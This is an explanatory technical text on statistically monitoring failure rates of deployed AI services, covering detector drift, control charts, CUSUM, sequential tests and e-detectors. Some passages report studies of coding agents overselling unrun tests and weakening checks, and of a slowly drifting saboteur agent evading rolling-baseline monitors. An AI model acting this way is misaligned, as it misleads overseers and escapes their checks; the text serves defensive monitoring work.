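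Results from before and after a change of detector may not be comparable, even when the change is known. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three model families score the same machine-learning research proposals. One new version was simply more lenient, which a conversion formula can largely correct. Another, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments still differed between proposals. No conversion can recover distinctions missing from the new scores. Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls before switching versions to decide whether to convert the old scores, rescore the old items or reject the new version.

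For a rate of rare failures, the safest course is to start a new baseline with each new detector and to run that detector on any old logs that still exist. Dobi and colleagues similarly relabel older data when instructions or policies change. OpenAI also recalculated GPT-5's results on its test set of difficult prompts after changing its graders.

A detector's specificity can fall when the traffic changes, even if the detector is frozen. If pharmacology students ask about lethal doses every exam season, more messages will resemble failures without being failures, and the detector will wrongly flag a larger share of harmless messages. Old anchors won't reveal this because they contain last season's questions, so people have to label newly flagged messages to detect it.

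### An example from coding agents

The Transluce study of coding agents shows how much uncertainty remains even for a failure about two thousand times as common as the one in the running example. Zhang and the team behind Transluce's transcript-analysis tool, Docent, built two language-model judges. One checked for *overselling*, such as reporting that tests had passed when the agent had never run them. The other checked for *monitor evasion*, in which the agent weakened a check on its work without the user's permission.

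For each judge, the team gave a Claude model a plain description of the behaviour and some annotated sessions, and had it draft detailed instructions, which they revised by hand. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases it had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the strongest case for the agent's innocence in each severe case and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. They used Claude Opus 5 for the final labels. Most of this work aimed to reduce false positives, which is sensible for a behaviour found in one session in fifty.

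The rate of about 2% comes entirely from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. The judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions there and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own traffic, they found severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions and severe overselling in 0.1% of 3,627.

The binomial formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3% for the rate of monitor evasion in SWE-chat. That interval is too narrow to describe coding agents in general, because a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. A different set of users could easily have produced half or double the rate.

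The interval also leaves out the judge's errors. The published rates are uncorrected shares of severe verdicts. If the judge wrongly rated 1% of non-severe sessions as severe and caught 90% of the severe ones, the Rogan-Gladen formula would lower the 1.9% rate to about 1.0%. Missed cases make the measured rate too low, and the team found lies by omission especially hard to detect, because the judge has to notice what an agent left out of a long session.

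### Traffic that nobody measures

All these methods assume that every interaction has some chance of being sampled. In practice, privacy promises, contracts and technical limits exclude whole classes of traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. They also excluded temporary chats, which users choose when they do not want a conversation saved, and traffic from OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models.

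Reweighting cannot repair such a gap, because the overall rate also depends on messages that had no chance of being measured, and the log contains none of them. Suppose the detector in the running example could read 70% of messages and found one failure per 100,000 of these, while the other 30% failed five times as often. The true overall rate would be 2.2 per 100,000, but a larger sample of readable messages would only give a more precise estimate of the rate among readable messages.

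It is hard to guess whether the error makes the measured rate too high or too low. People may prefer temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, which would make failures more common there, but some business customers use the models for narrow, routine tasks, where failures may be rarer. Attached files can also contain hidden instructions that don't appear in typed messages.

The gap can also create false trends. If the users who account for a fifth of all self-harm conversations switched to temporary chats, the measured rate of unsafe answers would fall by about a fifth even though the model would be no safer.

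## How do control charts and cumulative sums decide that a rate has changed?

An operator with a daily count of failures needs a rule for telling a real rise from bad luck. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs developed the *control chart* in the 1920s to solve the same problem in factories. An inspector plots each day's result on a graph with a centre line at the baseline and *control limits* three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits triggers an alarm. If the results follow a bell curve and the underlying rate has not changed, a point will fall above the upper limit 0.135% of the time, or about once in 740 days.

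Shewhart's chart works tolerably well when the daily count is around ten. The small service from the first section, with a million messages a day and an error-free detector, averages ten failures a day. Its upper limit is $10 + 3\sqrt{10}$, or about 19.5, so 20 or more failures in a day raise an alarm. When the rate has not changed, this happens on 0.35% of days, or about once in 290 days. That is more often than it would be under a bell curve, because a Poisson count has a longer upper tail. If the true rate doubles, each day has a 53% chance of reaching 20 failures, and the average wait for an alarm is just under two days.

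The chart works less well when failures are rarer. If the baseline is one failure in 10 million messages, the same service expects 0.1 failures a day. The limit is then 1.05, so two failures in one day cross it. That happens on about 0.5% of days, more than three times the nominal 0.135%. Raising the limit so that it takes three failures to cross it would reduce false alarms to one in nearly 18 years, but if the rate doubled, the average wait for an alarm would grow from 57 days to 871. No limit gives a result in between, because counts are whole numbers. At 0.01 expected failures a day, a single failure crosses the limit. The lower limit is negative in all these cases, so the chart can never signal that the rate has fallen.

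Some operators set much wider limits, which reduce false alarms but miss small changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services that rent out access to language models, run for more than four months to catch providers changing a model without notice. A result counted as a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. With limits at three standard deviations, more than half a million checks would have produced about 700 false alarms even if the results had followed a bell curve.

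### Charts of the gaps between failures

When most daily counts are zero, an operator can plot the gaps between failures instead. A *g chart* (for the geometric distribution) shows the number of interactions from one failure to the next, and a *t chart* shows the time. The g chart is usually the better choice for an AI service, because growing traffic shortens the time between failures even when the failure rate per interaction stays the same.

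If each interaction fails with probability $p$, the chance that a gap between failures is longer than $x$ interactions is $(1-p)^x$, or approximately $e^{-px}$. At one failure in 10 million messages, the average gap is ten days of the service's traffic. The standard deviation of a gap is about as large as its mean, so a limit three standard deviations below the mean would be negative. The operator instead has to choose the limit by the probability that a gap is shorter than it. Only 0.135% of gaps are shorter than 13,500 messages, or about 19 minutes of traffic.

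A g chart with that limit can quickly detect a very large increase in the failure rate. If a faulty release made failures a thousand times as common, about three gaps in four would be short enough to cause an alarm. But if the rate only doubled, 0.27% of gaps would be that short, and the alarm would take about 370 failures, or five years. One gap, like one daily count, contains too little evidence of a modest change, so the operator has to add up the evidence from many gaps or counts.

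### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954, the British statistician Ewan Page published a method for detecting a change in a rate, called the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. The operator chooses two rates, the baseline and a higher rate worth detecting. The method then scores each day's count by which of the two rates fits it better.

Let $\lambda_0$ be the expected daily count at the baseline and $\lambda_1$ the expected count after the change. The Poisson formula gives the probability of a count $k$ under each. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and its logarithm is the day's score:

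$$\ln\frac{e^{-\lambda_1}\lambda_1^k/k!}{e^{-\lambda_0}\lambda_0^k/k!} = k\,\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$$

For a baseline of 10 and a shift to 20, the score is the count times $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), minus 10. The score is positive for counts of 15 or more and negative otherwise. It averages −3.07 at the baseline rate and +3.86 after the rate doubles.

Simply adding up the scores would not work. After 100 quiet days the total would be around −307, and the doubled rate would have to last about 80 days just to bring it back to zero. *Many Steps into One* (2026) identifies this flaw in a rule for deciding when an AI agent should stop reusing a saved routine. Under that rule successes build up credit and failures use it up, so a routine with a long good record can fail for a long time before the agent drops it. Page avoided the problem by never letting the total fall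 below zero:

$$W_t = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{t-1} + k_t \ln 2 - 10\bigr)$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a chosen threshold, here $\ln 1000$, or 6.91. At that point, the counts since some recent day are at least 1,000 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the baseline. The invented sequence below shows the calculation when the true rate doubles at the start of day 8.

| Day | Failures | Score for the day | Running total |
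|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.68 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 11 | −2.38 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | −4.45 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 | +1.78 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 10 | −3.07 | 0 |
| 8 | 18 | +2.48 | 2.48 |
| 9 | 19 | +3.17 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 18 | +2.48 | 8.12 (alarm) |

None of the last three counts would have crossed Shewhart's limit of 19.5. Each is only mildly surprising by itself, but three in a row are strong evidence that the rate has changed.

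### Average run length and detection delay

Statisticians judge such a rule by two numbers. The *average run length* is the expected time until an alarm when nothing has changed, so longer is better. The *detection delay* is the time between a real change and the alarm.

With the height set at $\ln 1000$, the average run length is at least 1,000 days. To see why, imagine that the operator starts a new tally every morning and multiplies together the likelihood ratios of that day and all later days. While nothing has changed, each ratio is 1 on average, and it follows that any one tally has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The CUSUM alarms when one of the tallies gets there. Since only one new tally starts each day, the average wait is at least 1,000 days. (Newer methods called e-detectors extend this argument to less fully specified problems.)

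In this example the true average run length is about 6,000 days, longer than guaranteed, mainly because a total that reaches 6.91 usually overshoots it. Dividing the height, 6.91, by the average daily gain after the change, 3.86, gives a rough estimate of 1.8 days for the delay. The exact average is longer, about 2.5 days counting the day of the change, because the operator looks only once a day. The alarm comes by the end of the second day 59% of the time.

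A Shewhart chart with a similarly low false alarm rate would need a limit of 24 failures, and its average delay would be 4.7 days. The difference grows for smaller changes. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 10 to 15 would take about a week to detect it. A Shewhart chart with a limit of 22, which raises a false alarm every 1,430 days on average, would take 19 days.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The guaranteed run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it, so each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds only about 0.6 days to the delay in the example. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same trade-off with a change too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the paper's CUSUM detected the change after 60 observations. With a threshold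 of 1, it would have raised a false alarm long before the change.

*KAISEN* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for models that predict patients' risk of disease. Doubling the CUSUM's threshold lengthened the average run from 10 monitoring windows to 52, but it also raised the mean delay from 1.46 windows to 2.87. The higher threshold caught 38 of 48 changes, compared with 41 at the lower one. A mean delay that covers only the detected changes makes a strict threshold look faster than it is.

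False alarms arrive at nearly random times, so a chart with an average run length of 1,000 days still has about a 31% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page found his rule by intuition, and it took three decades to establish how good it is. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, supplied the first major result. He compared all rules with at least a given average run length and judged each by its worst average delay, which is the average delay when the change comes on the day, and after the history, that makes detection slowest. For a CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero. In the example, the total is zero on about nine ordinary days in ten, so the worst case is close to the usual one.

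No rule can have a worst average delay much shorter than

$$\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}, \qquad D = \lambda_1\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$$

when the required run length is long. The quantity $D$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two Poisson distributions. It is the average daily gain in evidence after the change, 3.86 in the example. Lorden showed that the CUSUM comes ever closer to this limit as the required run length increases. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the need for long run lengths and proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. Other standards favour other rules. If the aim is to maximise the chance of an alarm on the very day of the change, for example, Shewhart's chart is best.

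The limit explains why rare failures take so long to detect. When the baseline is 0.1 failures a day and the rate doubles, $D$ is only 0.039 a day, and a guaranteed run length of 1,000 days implies a delay of about 180 days. A better formula cannot shorten that delay by much, but grading ten times as many messages would cut it to about 18 days.

Both proofs assume that the counts are independent, that the operator knows the exact distribution before and after the change, and that the rate changes suddenly and only once. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes weaker results for dependent observations, which hold only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Mei argues that it is unrealistic in practice to assume that the operator knows both distributions.

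Of the two distributions, the one after the change is easier to do without. An operator rarely knows how large the next change will be, and a CUSUM tuned to the wrong size can be very slow. In the example, a rise from 10 to 14 failures a day still gives an average score of −0.3, so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of high counts. The average delay in such cases is finite, because the total keeps restarting from zero, but it can be too long to be useful. *Many Steps into One* corrects an earlier proof that it is infinite. A common remedy is to run several CUSUMs side by side, tuned to counts of 15, 20 and 40, for example. Three charts with heights of $\ln 3000$ together keep the guarantee of 1,000 days and add about 0.3 days to the delay for a doubling.

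The *exponentially weighted moving average* avoids the choice. Each day the operator adds, say, 20% of the new count to 80% of yesterday's average, so older counts gradually lose weight. The average varies a third as much as a single day's count, which lowers the three-standard-deviation limit from 19.5 to about 13.2. If the rate doubles, the average typically crosses that limit on the second day. But the chart has no equivalent of the CUSUM's simple guarantee, and a run of unusually good days leaves the average below the baseline, so it has further to rise before it crosses the limit.

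### Retries, viral prompts and weekly cycles

AI traffic constantly violates the independence assumption, because retries and automated clients produce failures in bursts. If the ten daily failures come in bursts of five, five bursts in one day are enough to reach the alarm height, and about 5% of ordinary days have at least that many. The CUSUM then gives a false alarm about every 16 days instead of every 6,000.

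An operator can detect the problem by dividing the variance of the daily counts by their mean over a quiet period. The ratio is close to 1 for Poisson counts but would be 5 here, an excess that statisticians call *overdispersion*. The most direct remedy is to count each user, or each group of near-identical prompts, at most once a day. The baseline in the example then becomes two bursts a day, and by Lorden's formula a doubling takes about nine days to detect instead of two. Nine days is the realistic estimate because ten failures in two bursts provide only as much evidence as two separate events.

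Where grouping is impractical, the operator can replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which has an extra parameter for the scatter. Another option is to replay old logs through the chart and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. The replay should reshuffle whole days or weeks, because shuffling single messages would break up the bursts. A few months of logs provide little evidence about false alarms that should happen once in three years, so a threshold set this way depends heavily on how well those months represent the future.

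When a viral prompt gets around a model's safeguards, the failure rate really does rise, so an alarm is correct even though nobody has changed the model. A second chart that counts each distinct prompt once helps to find the reason. If only the ordinary chart alarms, a few prompts are probably spreading, but if both alarm, the change is broader. Automated traffic can also hide a problem. If a company adds 500,000 harmless translation requests a day to the million other messages, the measured failure rate falls by a third, which is a good reason to chart automated and human traffic separately.

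Weekly cycles cause false alarms at predictable times. Suppose the service averages eight failures on each weekday and 15 on Saturdays and Sundays, when people ask about more personal subjects. The weekly average is still ten a day, but a CUSUM with a constant baseline of ten will raise three or four false alarms a year, nearly all at weekends. The remedy is a separate expectation for each day, which can allow for changes in traffic as well:

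$$W_t = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{t-1} + k_t \ln r - (r-1)\,N_t\,p_t\bigr)$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of interactions graded on day $t$, $p_t$ is the failure rate normally expected on that day of the week, and $r$ is the smallest multiple of that rate that would matter. With $r = 2$ and an expected count of ten, this is the same rule as before. School terms, holidays and exam seasons need similar adjustments, though a new service has no data from past years for estimating them.

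### When the baseline is an estimate

The formula also uses the normal rate, which in practice has to be estimated. Thirty normal days with ten failures each give 300 failures and a standard error of about 6%. If the true rate is 6% higher than the estimate, the average run length falls from about 6,000 days to about 2,100. If it is 6% lower, false alarms are rarer but real changes take longer to detect. A baseline from a single week has about twice the standard error.

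A longer baseline period reduces the error but may include data from an older model or a different mix of users. The operator can instead set the threshold for the upper end of the plausible range of baselines and accept a longer delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual problem by fixing the tolerable delay for one harmful rate and then making false alarms as rare as possible across the possible baselines. This suits an operator who knows which failure rate would be unacceptable but is unsure what rate is normal.

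Borrowing a baseline from another system is even riskier. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built CUSUM alarms that learn from an agent's healthy runs and warn when a new run departs from them. A monitor trained on Qwen 2.5 agents did no better than chance on Llama 3.1 agents with the same tasks and tools, and raised false alarms in 75% of their healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.53 to 0.89.

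Even a good baseline goes out of date. An operator can keep updating it from recent data, but slow deterioration then becomes part of the baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, show both problems in a simulation of five agents that learn from one another. A Shewhart chart with fixed limits alarmed repeatedly as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. Limits based on the previous 200 steps stopped these false alarms. They also caught an agent that switched to sabotaging its answers within ten steps, but largely missed one that made the same switch over 800 steps. Helm and colleagues prove that a saboteur that changes slowly enough can evade any rolling baseline of the kind they study. An operator can use a rolling chart to catch sudden changes and also compare each month with a fixed reference month to catch slow ones, though the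 second comparison will also flag harmless drift.

### From failures to flags

This section has so far assumed an error-free detector. In the running example, a doubling of true failures adds 9,000 flags to the usual million. In theory, a CUSUM of the flags would detect this quickly. The evidence would grow by an average of about 40 a day, so the total would reach 6.91 in roughly four hours if the operator updated it often enough.

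In practice, the chart can't reliably detect the doubling that quickly, because ordinary shifts in what people ask about can change the count by more than the doubling does. A threshold based on Poisson scatter would cause constant false alarms, and one that allowed for the real scatter might miss the doubling.

Human review of 2,000 random flags a day gives a slower but more reliable signal. When the true rate doubles, confirmed failures rise from about 18 to 35 a day, so a CUSUM of these counts gains 6.7 a day on average and would alarm within a day or two.

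### CUSUMs on language models

The Bernoulli CUSUM, which monitors binary outcomes, is well established outside AI. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) names surgery as its first major application, where it tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable baseline. The chart updates after every operation, or every graded answer, rather than once a day.

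*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bernoulli CUSUM to monitor companies that host the same openly available model. The companies run it on different hardware and software, sometimes in compressed form, and the quality of the answers can drop without notice. A program called FACET sends a customer's requests to the cheapest provider that has passed a quality test, and the CUSUM then tracks that provider's share of correct answers. When the CUSUM raises an alarm, FACET stops using the provider for that kind of task.

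He and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded answers in which an approved provider suddenly got worse. A router that re-tested all providers only every 400 rounds sent 14.3% of requests to providers below the required quality. Adding FACET's continuous monitoring to the same router cut that share to between 0.3% and 0.5%, so the monitoring accounts for most of the improvement in this test. The detection delay closely followed Lorden's formula, in which the delay for small drops in accuracy grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The evidence from real use is thinner, because no provider's quality collapsed during a 36-hour live run with 538 customer requests, so the run didn't test the CUSUM's ability to detect one. The threshold, $\ln 100$, guarantees an average of only 100 graded answers before a false alarm, which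 is too few for a busy service.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the theory within a single answer to find where a model starts making things up. The unit is one token, a word or part of a word, and the average run length is 100 tokens. Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Including the misses raised the delay to 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traces much of the shortfall to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence, so a better rule for adding up the scores would not have closed the gap. The false-alarm rate is also high for practical use. A typical answer in the test had about 120 tokens, so even a wholly accurate one would set off about one alarm on average.

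Yao Xie argues that running a language model is a problem of statistical process control, the discipline that grew out of Shewhart's charts. In Xie's view, testing before release cannot settle whether a system is reliable, because the system and its users keep changing afterwards. Xie would therefore look for changes in how the system behaves given what has happened so far, which allows for the dependence that the classical proofs exclude. After an alarm, the operator may have to do more than search for a cause. Error rates measured before the change may no longer hold, so the operator may also have to suspend any guarantees based on them and measure again. Xie's article proposes a programme of research and reports no experiments, so the case for using these methods on live traffic still rests on small tests like those of He and colleagues.

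Control charts and cumulative sums depend on tracking a number that changes when the system fails. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that as conversations grew longer, the models' accuracy fell but two automatic measures of answer quality rose, because the failing answers became more alike and each still read coherently. An alarm set for falling quality would not have gone off. A chart with limits on both sides might have alarmed, but the change would have looked like an improvement. None of the drift detectors in the study passed its tests. Counting graded failures avoids this problem, though it costs far more than computing a score from the text.

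## How can the data be checked continuously without multiplying false alarms?

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if someone runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. An operator who repeats the test every morning risks another false alarm each time. In 1974 the medical statistician Klim McPherson published a short table showing the effect of repeated testing in clinical trials. Ten tests at the 5% level on accumulating data give a false positive almost 20% of the time, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*.

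The chance of a false alarm is about 37% with 100 evenly spaced checks and about 53% with 1,000, and a false alarm is certain with unlimited checks. The risk keeps growing because each time a running service's data grow a hundredfold, the old data make up only 1% of the total, so the test is practically a new one with its own 5% chance of error.

Tests on separate batches produce false alarms even faster. Fifty independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates a chatbot that invents facts in a steady 28% of conversations, just below a limit of 30%. In the simulation, an operator who computes a new confidence interval every week gets four false alarms in 50 weeks.

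### Wald's two boundaries

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which factories used for quality control during the Second World War, was an early solution. After each observation, the tester compares how well two hypotheses explain all the data so far, and stops when the evidence for either one is strong enough.

Suppose the small service with a million messages a day watches a failure that normally occurs about once a day, and the operator wants to know whether the rate has doubled. By the Poisson formula, a day with $k$ failures is $2^k/e$ times as probable at two failures a day as at one. Multiplying these daily ratios gives the likelihood ratio for the whole period. The operator accepts a 5% chance ($\alpha$) of reporting a doubling that has not happened and a 10% chance ($\beta$) of missing a real one. Wald's approximate boundaries for the likelihood ratio are then

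$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \approx 0.105 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 18$$

The table translates them into limits on the total number of failures, for an invented sequence of counts.

| Day | Failures | Total | "Normal" at or below | "Doubled" at or above | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 8 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.40 |
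| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 13 | 5.08 |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 22.0 |

On day 8 the total reaches the upper limit and the operator concludes that the rate has doubled. The test takes about a week on average under either hypothesis. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need 13 days.

Wald's test has no guaranteed end date, but here it would end in under two weeks on average even at 1.44 failures a day, where the evidence favours neither hypothesis. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that clinical researchers avoided the test because it may never end if the truth lies between the two hypotheses, a fear that is exaggerated here.

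Wald's test stops for good once it has declared the rate normal, which is the more serious problem for monitoring because the rate may double the next day. Restarting the test whenever the likelihood ratio falls below 1 solves this and turns the test into a CUSUM. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that Wald's test also requires the relevant probability distributions, which the operator of an AI service rarely knows.

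### Spending an error budget

Clinical trials usually have only a few planned looks at the data, so researchers can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among them. McPherson's table gives a p-value threshold of 0.0107 at each of ten looks. For five looks, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) compare three schemes in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. Pocock's scheme requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming scheme is very strict early on but ends near 0.04, so a trial that runs to its planned end faces a final threshold only slightly stricter than 0.05.

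*Alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, lets researchers check the data without fixing the dates of the looks in advance. They choose a function that sets how much of the 5% they may have used by the time a fraction $t$ of the planned data has arrived. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the function that imitates Pocock's scheme as $\alpha\ln(1+(e-1)t)$. Halfway through the trial, researchers may have used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points under this function and about 0.6 under the O'Brien-Fleming version.

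An AI service has no planned final sample, so $t$ is undefined. An operator could still divide the 5% among infinitely many looks, for example by giving look $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$. With daily looks, the threshold on day 365 would be about one in 4.4 million. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this kind of correction on simulated data and found it gave much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous use. The correction treats every look as a separate test, even though today's total consists almost entirely of data already in yesterday's.

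### Betting against the baseline

Methods designed for continuous use are based on an argument about gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets every day that the failure rate has risen. A day with $k$ failures multiplies the gambler's wealth by $2^k/e$, which is about 0.37 for a day without failures and 5.9 for a day with four. If failures follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one a day, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the mean is lower, the gambler loses on average. The last column of the table shows the gambler's wealth.

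Now suppose that nothing is wrong and the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Fair or losing bets cannot raise the average, so on any later day the average wealth over all possible histories is still at most 1. Let $q$ be the share of histories in which the wealth has reached 20 by that day. Those histories alone contribute at least $20q$ to the average. The others contribute at least zero, because the gambler can never go into debt. Therefore $20q \le 1$, and $q$ is at most 5%. The same holds on every later day, so the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5%. In general,

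$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

This is *Ville's inequality*, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. An operator can look at the wealth as often as desired, stop early or continue longer than planned, and the bound still holds. In the table, the wealth of 22 on day 8 would justify an alarm at the 5% level. (Wald's upper boundary of 18 has a guarantee of only 1 in 18, or 5.6%, though the true error is usually smaller because the wealth tends to overshoot.)

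An *e-value* is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. An *e-process* is a running record, such as the gambler's wealth, that remains an e-value no matter when the operator decides to stop. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so an operator who does not know how large a rise to expect can split the starting money among bets on a 50% rise, a doubling and a tenfold rise. Guarantees that hold under any stopping rule are called *anytime-valid*. Xie considers them a natural fit for language models because people prompt the same system repeatedly and use its outputs selectively.

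The gambler's record can also produce more familiar statistics, such as p-values. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) defined p-values for people who watch an A/B test, a comparison of two versions of a web page, while it is still running. Dividing 1 by the gambler's highest wealth so far gives such an *always-valid p-value*. In the table it is 0.20 on day 7 and 0.045 on day 8. If nothing is wrong, the chance that it ever falls below 0.05 is at most 5%.

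A *confidence sequence* is an interval of plausible failure rates that is updated as data arrive. The analyst runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the bet has not yet reached 20 times its starting stake. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true rate at every moment. Adobe uses these intervals in a commercial testing service, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports results from thousands of real experiments.

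The tradeoff is wider intervals. For data that follow a bell curve, a standard type of confidence sequence is at least about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, and it is that narrow only near the sample size for which the analyst tuned it. Even then, matching the ordinary interval's precision takes about 2.4 times as much data.

### Two promises about false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a monitor will *ever* raise a false alarm. A CUSUM comes with a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm (the average run length) is long. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, stresses how different these guarantees are. With a 5% limit of the first kind, at least 95% of monitors on a healthy system never raise an alarm. The second allows every monitor to raise a false alarm eventually, as long as the average wait is long enough.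 *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) also lists a compromise that limits the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, which would suit a three-month pilot.

A monitor meant to run for years usually needs a limit on how often false alarms occur rather than on the chance of ever raising one. A lifetime limit of 5% has to be divided among all the days on which a change might begin, so the share for each day must shrink over time, which makes later changes harder to detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs.

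Suppose the failure normally occurs once a day and the share for starting day $j$ is $1/(j(j+1))$, which adds up to 1 over all days. By the same rough formula as for the CUSUM, a doubling of the failure rate takes about 20 days to detect if it occurs on day 10, 32 days if on day 100, and 44 days if on day 1,000. A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days takes about 18 days whenever the doubling occurs. The lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm is also much less useful if the operator resets the monitor after an alarm or a new release, because the limit starts over at each reset. It makes more sense for a one-time decision that is hard to reverse.

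However, a rule with a long average run length can still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time and otherwise waits 2,000 days has an average run length of about 1,000 days, but it would be of little practical use.

### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues found a way to guarantee the average run length without a full probability model of the data. A new gambler enters the game each day with a wealth of 1, and an *e-detector* adds up the wealth of all of them:

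$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1)$$

Here $L_t$ is the day's multiplier. When nothing has changed, it must average at most 1, whatever happened on earlier days. The alarm sounds when $M_t$ reaches a threshold $b$, such as 1,000.

The guarantee holds because gamblers gain nothing on average in a fair game, so their expected total wealth is no more than the money they brought in, 1 for each day. At the time of the alarm they hold at least $b$, so on average at least $b$ days must have passed. Using the richest gambler's wealth instead of the sum gives a version of the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator cannot calculate a tighter threshold, because at the same threshold the sum always alarms at least as early and has the same guarantee.

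E-detectors also limit false alarms early in monitoring. Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm by day $t$ is at most $t/b$, where $b$ is the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance is at most 3% in the first 30 days. The false-alarm budget can also be based on the number of samples examined instead of the number of days, which is convenient when the amount of reviewing varies.

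The multiplier can also be built without a Poisson formula. For a service that averages ten failures a day, the gambler can keep half the money and stake the other half on a ticket that pays one tenth of the stake for every failure. The multiplier is then $L_t = 0.5 + K_t/20$, where $K_t$ is the day's count. Its average is at most 1 whenever the expected count, given everything that happened before, is at most ten, regardless of the variance or shape of the distribution. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses bets of this type to construct its intervals.

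This protects the operator from false alarms caused by bursts of failures. If the ten failures arrive in bursts of five, the Poisson CUSUM from the previous section raises a false alarm about every 16 days. The e-detector still averages at least 1,000 days between false alarms, as long as each burst ends on the day it starts.

The e-detector is also much slower. If the rate doubles soon after it starts, the alarm takes about 15 days, compared with 2.5 for the Poisson CUSUM. If it has been running for a year or more, the delay is closer to a week because its sum has built up. When failures are independent, the extra delay has no benefit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reports a simulation in which all methods had an average run length of 1,000 and the CUSUM knew the distributions before and after the change. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the Shiryaev-Roberts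 procedure, the classical counterpart of the e-detector's sum, was faster when the change came later.

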